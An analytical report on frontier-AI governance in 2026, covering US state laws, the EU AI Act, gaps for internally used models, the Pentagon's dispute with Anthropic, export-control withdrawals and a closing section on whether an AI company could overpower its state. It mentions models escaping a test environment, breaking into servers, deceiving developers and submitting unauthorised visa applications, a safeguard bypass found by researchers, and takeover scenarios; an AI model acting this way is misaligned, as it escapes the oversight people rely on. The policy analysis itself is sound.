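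DIGIT can write regulations, and the act allows it to consider new reporting requirements. It also decides what a registration form must contain. The statute lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but DIGIT could presumably ask for a list of large training runs or internal models without a new law.

The European Commission can inspect models more directly. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the model's programming interface or source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began, so by December the Commission had held them for only four months.

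### Who can order a stop

Among the states, New York and Illinois come closest to licensing frontier developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current registration, but it qualifies by filing a form and paying its share of the office's costs. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

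The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. By September 2026, Governor Hochul was considering mechanisms to isolate or switch off an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The current act does not require them.

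The EU can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider that refuses. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. But withdrawal and recall apply only to the European market, so they could keep a dangerous model away from European customers while the company's staff in San Francisco went on using it.

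The authority with the strongest legal powers is thousands of miles from most of the developers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can do little more than read summaries and sue for up to $1 million per violation.

### Models that never go on sale

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how well the law covers models that a company uses but does not release. They read four frameworks: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps.

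The first problem is uncertainty about whether internal use counts. In the state laws, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps its model to itself never has to publish a release report. Its framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California nor New York defines that word. Daily use by a hundred engineers would surely qualify, but a small team running a prototype for a month might not, even if the prototype is more dangerous. Illinois copied the undefined phrase into its own law several months after the paper appeared.

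The law in Europe is harder to interpret. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its duties on general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the act. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts the system into service. They conclude that the duties would cover most internal models in operational use.

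That conclusion seems too confident. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lawyer could argue from either sentence, and recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not themselves create duties.

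The second gap is that the law requires checks at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. A company can treat each small change as immaterial, even when the changes add up to a large one. Even the EU's Code, which requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, lets the provider decide when that has happened.

The third is that officials often need some information before they can request more. AIREA would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, far more than any state can demand, but the department would need to know whom to ask and what to ask for. The bill would ban non-compliant developers from deploying a model, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could therefore run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of its duty to participate,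 without anyone detecting it.

This last argument is convincing for an undeclared project but weaker for a known developer. The department could write to OpenAI every month to ask what it was training, although checking the answers would still be difficult.

Their evidence is the wording of the rules, which shows what a developer could lawfully leave out but cannot show that any developer has done so. SB 53 had taken effect only that month. The Hugging Face breach the following summer supported their main point, though, because it came mainly from an internal prototype.

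### Earlier rules, other bills and other countries

For about 15 months, a US federal rule applied much earlier in a model's life. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from companies training models above 10^26 FLOP. The companies had to report current and planned training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and what safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run.

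President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a regulation to make the reports quarterly. Since then, federal reviews have mostly been voluntary, and states have begun passing their own laws. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal statute could leave California with weaker rules than it has now.

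Each of these states also allows a developer to report incidents under a federal standard that is at least as demanding as its own. A developer that chooses this route breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The standard can be a guidance document, so a state could give legal force to federal advice that had none. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

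Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the shortage of qualified outsiders. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Either could have made a system like Illinois's work better, though SB 813's legal protection would have rewarded developers for finding a lenient certifier.

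No British statute requires a frontier developer to announce a training run or submit a model for testing. AISI is probably the most capable government tester, but it has less legal authority over developers than New York's DIGIT.

China has stronger powers over products. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Officials can inspect providers, demand an explanation of the training data and order a service to suspend operations. But the rules expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore keep a dangerous model in-house without breaking these rules, although the Chinese state has many other ways to pressure a domestic company.

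### Six months of internal use

Suppose a Californian developer with $2 billion in revenue finishes training a model on 1 January 2027, using well over 10^26 FLOP. Its staff in California use the model for research until the company releases it on 1 July. The company has already registered in New York and Illinois because of its older models.

On the first day, no law requires the company to tell any state that the new model exists. New York and Illinois have the company's name, addresses, owners and contact details. Officials in Washington have no statutory right to advance notice, though under the 2023 order they would have heard about the training run while the company was still planning it. AISI knows about the model only if the company has told it.

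Around the end of March, California's Office of Emergency Services should receive its first summary of any assessment the company has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. Illinois's emergency management agency should receive one too. The law does not require the summary to name the model, describe its abilities or include test results. California lets the developer choose another "reasonable" schedule, so the summary could arrive later. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any other schedule.

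The company may not have to disclose anything about this model to New York, because the state's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The act would probably apply if a few employees in the company's Manhattan office started using the model.

Now suppose that on 10 March the model breaks into another company's servers and steals some data, but nobody is hurt. The developer has no duty to report the break-in to any of the three states unless the model also deceived it in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk. If the model did, and the developer's staff realised this the same day, the developer would have to tell Illinois by 13 March, New York by the same date if that state's act applied, and California by 25 March.

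What the European Commission learns depends on the company's plans and on whether the act covers internal use, which is unsettled. If the company intends to sell the model in Europe, it should notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 FLOP. That would be some time in 2026, and the Commission would be the first authority to find out. If the company intends to keep the model in California for internal use, it can argue that the act does not apply, and the Commission may learn nothing.

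A second set of summaries is due around the end of June. On 1 July the company must publish a report describing the model's intended uses, the results of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The report must include the release date, but the company can leave out how long its staff had already been using the model.

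## How far did the US government control developers in 2026?

Congress has given federal officials no specific authority over frontier models, so in 2026 the Trump administration relied on powers meant for other purposes. It used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from military work and export controls to make the company withdraw two models. It also asked developers for early access to new models and for a public safety pledge. None of these measures stopped a developer from training a model, and only the export controls restricted who inside a company could use one.

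| Episode | What the government knew, and from whom | Legal power | What developers did | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on Anthropic, from 27 February | Anthropic's terms, from negotiations; Claude's behaviour, from its own tests and use | Two procurement laws on supply-chain risk | Anthropic kept two restrictions and sued | None directly |
| Executive order, 2 June | Whatever developers chose to show it | The president's authority over federal agencies | OpenAI limited one release on request | None, unless a developer offered access |
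| Export-control directive, 12–30 June | A way round Fable 5's safeguards, from Amazon researchers | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers | Covered foreign employees, but not training |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Incidents that companies had disclosed | None | Six companies signed | Covers training, but only as a promise |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

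US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, then a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, which is mostly undisputed.

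Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

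Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier should have no veto over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that the company had expected the Pentagon to call in real time to request an exception, which could be a serious handicap in combat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both sides also had more practical interests, as the Pentagon wanted a product without conditions and Anthropic had built its reputation on safety.

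On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind President Biden's reporting rule, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

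At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to phase it out. Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Claude within days. After Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

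The contractor ban could have hurt Anthropic far more than the lost contracts did. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and also sells services to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have forced Amazon to drop one of them. Without rented computers, Anthropic would have struggled to train new models or even run its existing ones. The ban was the closest the administration came to having power over the company's internal work, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. The law he cited lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but not order a general boycott.

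On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. The courts reached opposite results, largely because the laws define the risk differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains:

- Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin struck down this designation on 27 August.
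- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

Lin found very little support for the security claim. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But a deployed copy of Claude does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael sent Amodei a contract draft with the message "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the administration had punished Anthropic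 for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's good intentions made no difference because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

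Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reading is very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could presumably designate any of them after a failed negotiation. Anthropic complained in its petition for a rehearing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon needs to know whether a model will refuse an order, but it could buy a different model instead of designating the developer, and Lin agreed it was free to do so.

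Anthropic filed the petition for rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

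Anthropic kept developing models throughout the dispute, and officials learned about the most capable one, Mythos, from the company itself. Anthropic briefed several agencies on the model before letting anyone outside the company use it in April. The administration therefore relied on Anthropic to be candid, although it had just called the company a threat to national security.

### The June order

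Mythos's ability to find software flaws alarmed officials, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order on reviewing such models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) links the delay to concerns about American competitiveness. The draft asked for up to 90 days of government access to each new model, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

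The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a review with these steps:

1. Federal agencies devise classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides.
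3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Developers can decline all of this. The order rests on the president's authority over federal agencies and includes an express statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The 30-day window applies only when a developer plans to release a model, so it would not cover a model kept for the developer's own staff. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, they would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

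The administration's main security argument was that seeing a model first would give officials time to use it to find flaws in government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities, and fix them before attackers had anything similar. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs. This is a good reason for officials to have early access, but a weaker one for them to help choose a private company's customers.

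The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those developers may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. They write for a law firm that advises such companies, so they have a professional interest in taking this risk seriously.

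### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement (quoted in Willison, 2026).

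American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, which is how an export rule could apply to people working in a San Francisco office. Anthropic presumably could not check every user's nationality that evening, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The warning had come from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the government learned of the problem from Amazon, Anthropic's cloud provider and investor, and not from government testers. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern, so the public knows the reasons for the ban mainly from Anthropic, which wanted it lifted.

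The government had a serious case for acting. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same level, on general sale behind filters, so a reliable way around them could have given criminals the same help.

Anthropic called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It probably would, since any developer's filters can be bypassed. But this objection to the standard doesn't establish how dangerous this bypass was.

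Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. This was a notable concession while its own product was off the market, but it also served the company's interests. Clear rules would have protected it from a sudden intervention on a Friday evening, and a company that already spends heavily on safety might meet them more easily than its rivals.

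Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Of the four actions, only the directive legally restricted a developer's own staff, and American employees could still use the models and train new ones. Limiting who may see a technology also does little to contain a model that escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's did a month later.

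The administration relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026). On 30 June Fable 5 returned to general sale, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer filters, which suggests officials worried mainly about who could use the models.

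### Voluntary review or licensing?

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. The administration had requested the limit, although agencies had not finished the review framework that the order called for.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued that voluntary review had become licensing in practice. He is hard to dismiss as an opponent of the administration because he had worked for it, but he was not neutral about Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court docket lists him as a signatory of a brief supporting the company against the Pentagon.

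The events of June support Ball's argument. The Commerce Department had just forced a product off the market within hours, so a developer could reasonably treat the department's next request as an order. The June order's clause ruling out compulsory licensing offered little protection, because it limits only what that order authorises and does not restrict export controls.

"Licensing" is not quite the right word, though. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing a permit, and OpenAI already reserved unrestricted versions of its cyber models for vetted customers, so it may not have needed much persuading. No developer is known to have refused a request, so it is unclear what would have happened if one had. In some ways the arrangement was worse for developers than licensing, since licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. It was also less useful to the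 government, which gained influence over releases but not over models that stayed inside the company.

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the tests and the review framework. The administration has not published the framework, and the order classified the tests. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose classification criteria are public.

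Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, as OpenAI feared had happened by accident with ExploitBench, and publishing tests built on unfixed flaws would help attackers. But officials could keep the questions secret and still explain how a review works, how long it takes and how a developer can dispute the result. The order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process.

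Secrecy makes it hard for developers to prepare, since they don't know what threshold to stay below. Outsiders also can't see whether officials treat similar models alike. This is particularly awkward for Anthropic, which is suing Hegseth. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the official who decides whether an Anthropic model is covered answers to him. The decision may well be fair, but nobody without a security clearance can check.

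### Can the government judge the models?

The June order gave the main decisions to the NSA and did not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which had worked with frontier developers for longer. In August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. Because CAISI's access comes from these agreements, it depends on the developers' continued cooperation.

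By late 2026 the office, now renamed CAISSI, had a reported budget of $10 million, one-twentieth of the maximum value of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Its top post was vacant, and it had stopped publishing its work. A small team can still learn a lot when a developer supplies the model and answers questions, but it cannot examine many models in depth at once or keep building new tests as demanding as Britain's Zero Energy range.

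While CAISSI publishes nothing, it can still brief officials privately, but independent researchers cannot check its methods and customers cannot compare its findings with the developer's claims. The vacancy may matter just as much, because a testing office needs someone senior enough to tell the White House that a popular product is dangerous.

The NSA has far more money than CAISI and many specialists in breaking into computers, so the federal government is probably better at judging cyber abilities than CAISI's budget suggests. It looks weaker in biology and chemistry, because the June order set up no comparable tests for them. Even in cyber, the finding that led to the June ban came from a company.

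### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins over the summer, officials also had to worry about models that caused harm without a malicious user. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump wants officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

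The Accord fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and the Hindustan Times describe four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
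- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

The Accord therefore covers the training stage, which the June order largely did not. But no information goes to the government under any of the four layers, so officials may know no more about a model than they did before. The Accord also has no legal force, though the signatories left open the possibility of its measures becoming law. Trump called it "morally binding". A pledge that sounded firm suited him because he had ruled out federal regulation, even though some industry leaders were asking for it.

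On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael. The next day El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released so far gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord.

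The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It is supposed to settle by 12 February 2027, 120 days later, how the government should handle the technology. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At the first meeting, its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

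Michael's task is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could help a great deal, since the state laws would not have required either the Hugging Face or the Medicare breach to be reported. The Force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Without a law requiring notification, they would have to enforce that warning through other powers, such as contracts and export controls.

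The choice of Michael may make developers less willing to report. In his memo, he called Anthropic a hostile party and counted its statements to the press as evidence of risk. A company that expects the Pentagon to use its reports in a contract dispute has a reason to report as little as possible.

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six companies to set dates for carrying out the Accord. According to the White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

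On this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before a company has any minimum standards to audit. Companies promised the president they would meet both dates, but missing them would not be illegal.

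## Could a company become too powerful for its state?

No AI company could resist its government by force today. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written just after the Pentagon banned Anthropic, warns that the company is building a power base that might one day rival the US military. But the essay accepts that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful". When the government objected to two of Anthropic's models in June, the company withdrew them within hours.

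The concern is about a future company with far better models, which could be "too powerful" in several senses. A company **defeats** its state if it can refuse an order and withstand whatever force the government uses to enforce it. It **captures** the state if officials still give the orders but the company largely decides what they say. It **outpaces** the state if it acts before officials can notice and respond, even if it would obey an order to stop.

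### Four premises

For a company to defeat its state, four things would have to be true:

1. One company gains a large lead in capability over all the others.
2. It keeps the leading model to itself.
3. It turns the lead into economic, political or military power.
4. The state fails to act in time.

No AI company currently has a large lead over its competitors, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years. But the post predicts that the gap will widen if AI greatly accelerates AI research, because the first company to reach that point would improve much faster than the others until they caught up.

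Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its models start to multiply its research speed by ten. By the time the runner-up reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. With a multiplier of 1.9, METR's November estimate for Anthropic, it would have made less than six. A decisive lead therefore requires much greater acceleration than METR has found. Rivals would also have to be unable to copy the leader, but for now they can do so fairly well. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, which implies a lag of about a year.

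Secrecy would cost the company revenue, though Stix and colleagues explained why a model that can do AI research might be worth more in-house. A future leading developer might also decide to say less to avoid being singled out. Before the events of June, Anthropic had told Washington more than any other developer about why its models were dangerous, and Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 21* that this made it the easiest company to single out.

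Planned Obsolescence does not treat secrecy as essential, however. If the company sold its model, the police and the armed forces might come to rely on it for protection against other AI. A model trained to be loyal to the company's chief executive would then be like a government staffed by double agents. The post proposes two rules to prevent this:

- Companies must offer for sale any model that they use internally.
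- Companies must train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop an executive from secretly retraining them.

A third party would check that developers comply with both requirements, to sell access to their models and to train them to obey the law. Compulsory sale would stop one company from having exclusive use of the best model, but it would also have put on the market the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Training models to obey the law seems safer, provided someone can tell whether a developer has done it.

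*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build factories that make more robots. A leading AI company could use this to build an automated army from scratch. It could also seize an existing automated force through a cyberattack, which can give the attacker control of such weapons as well as disable them. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and obedient machines would remove that check.

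The case that a company could become too powerful for its state rests almost entirely on forecasts. Only cyberattack capabilities have been measured, and Astra's best results came from a simulated network without defenders. An automated army would need land, steel, explosives and a long series of deliveries, any of which a government could notice. Dario Amodei, who heads an AI company, nevertheless takes the danger seriously. In January 2026 he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The admission was awkward for someone in his position, although it also made his product sound important.

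Companies' financial power is easier to document. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. This explains why the expertise is in companies, but it is poor evidence that they could win a fight with a state, since most of what they buy is useful for running AI and little else. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, add that some technology firms' valuations exceed the GDP of many small countries. The two are hard to compare, because a valuation is the price of owning a company and GDP is what a country produces in a year.

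Whether a state would act in time depends mostly on how much warning it got. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* is a March 2025 forum post about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. It dismisses most ways of evading a determined government as foolish. The exception is a jump in capability so fast that even the government with jurisdiction over the company's staff and leaders could not respond in time.

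The four premises are not independent, because a sudden acceleration in AI research would widen the lead, make the model more valuable to keep, bring new weapons closer and leave officials less time. If they were independent and each had an even chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. Readers who expect such an acceleration therefore have good reason to take the argument seriously, though others can reasonably treat it as remote.

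### What the state still has

A developer's staff and data centres are on territory that a government controls with courts, police and an army. A court can freeze the company's bank accounts, and police can arrest its executives or occupy its buildings. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* complains that people who work on AI overlook this and picture a contest between companies, with governments in the background. A company that "won" this contest would still have to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI. The post argues that this would mean gaining control of every government on Earth, and asks why they would allow it.

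That is a good objection to researchers who join a company hoping it will steer the world. It is weaker against the four premises, because a company could be too strong for its own government without controlling any other. Governments also have to notice something before they can refuse to allow it.

Data centres also need electricity. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could cut a developer off from the grid or threaten to. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, so an unauthorised share of it would be hard to hide. They describe the grids as state-owned, which is often untrue in America, but regulators have authority over private utilities too. A data centre with its own gas turbines would still need a pipeline, which a state could also shut off.

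Chips give the state similar leverage. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. That leverage shrinks after training, because a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The state is therefore in a strong position against a company that still has to train its model, but a copy of a trained model could survive a raid on the data centre.

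The March 2025 post also lists laws that a government could use, including export controls and the Defense Production Act. Its author is not a lawyer and took much of the list from a chatbot. But the post also described officials visiting AI companies informally to follow their progress, with legal powers in reserve, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes something close to this in 2026. The White House asked Anthropic to hold back a model, although it had no specific authority to block it. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it did not want to worsen a bad relationship. This kind of influence works only while the company needs the government's goodwill.

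History is partly reassuring. By the post's account, governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had moderate success with missile technology and failed with cryptography. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that no private company has ever governed a dual-use technology on its own terms, but concedes that the US government lost the fight over encryption once open-source versions had spread. In that case the technology got beyond everyone's control, rather than a company defeating the state, and model weights are much more like encryption software than like uranium.

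Stratechery argues more bluntly that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the US government will not tolerate a company that sets terms for its military, and will make it submit, destroy it or remove its chief executive. But the essay also says that America could bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already had the bomb. By that logic, a government that waited for a company to acquire something comparable would have waited too long. The essay convincingly explains why a state would want to act, but not why it would act early enough.

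### Can a company escape these powers?

**Dependence** could make a government reluctant to use its powers. Planned Obsolescence raises the fear that people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". A mild version of this occurred in early 2026, when, according to Segal, the US military was using Claude to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems on the day of the ban. The Pentagon depended on having a frontier model, but more than one company could sell it one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues more generally that a government with only one capable vendor has no leverage over it, so governments have a reason to keep several in business.

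Most other countries have no domestic vendor. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost everyone else uses frontier models through online services that someone abroad can switch off. A country that loses access may still face attackers whose models are nearly as good. Segal warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or regulation. The US government had foreigners cut off in June 2026, and the effect on a hospital in a third country would be much the same whether a government or a company ordered it.

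Lobbying is a more ordinary way to weaken a state. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because the people who run them tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it. The paper mentions one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. This is troubling, but one site is weak evidence that companies can control public opinion.

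A government can also be lax without anyone having captured it, and it is hard to tell whether it yielded to lobbying or sincerely agreed with the companies. Successful lobbying could explain why New York dropped its proposed ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but so could a governor's sincere fear of driving business away. At the federal level, Trump ruled out regulation while some industry leaders were asking for it.

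The one informative test of **moving abroad** is the start-up Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). Fortune (2026) reports that Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus and close the start-up's remaining Chinese operations. Chinese officials opened a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. By March they had summoned its chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's state planning commission prohibited the $2 billion purchase and told the parties to cancel it, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026).

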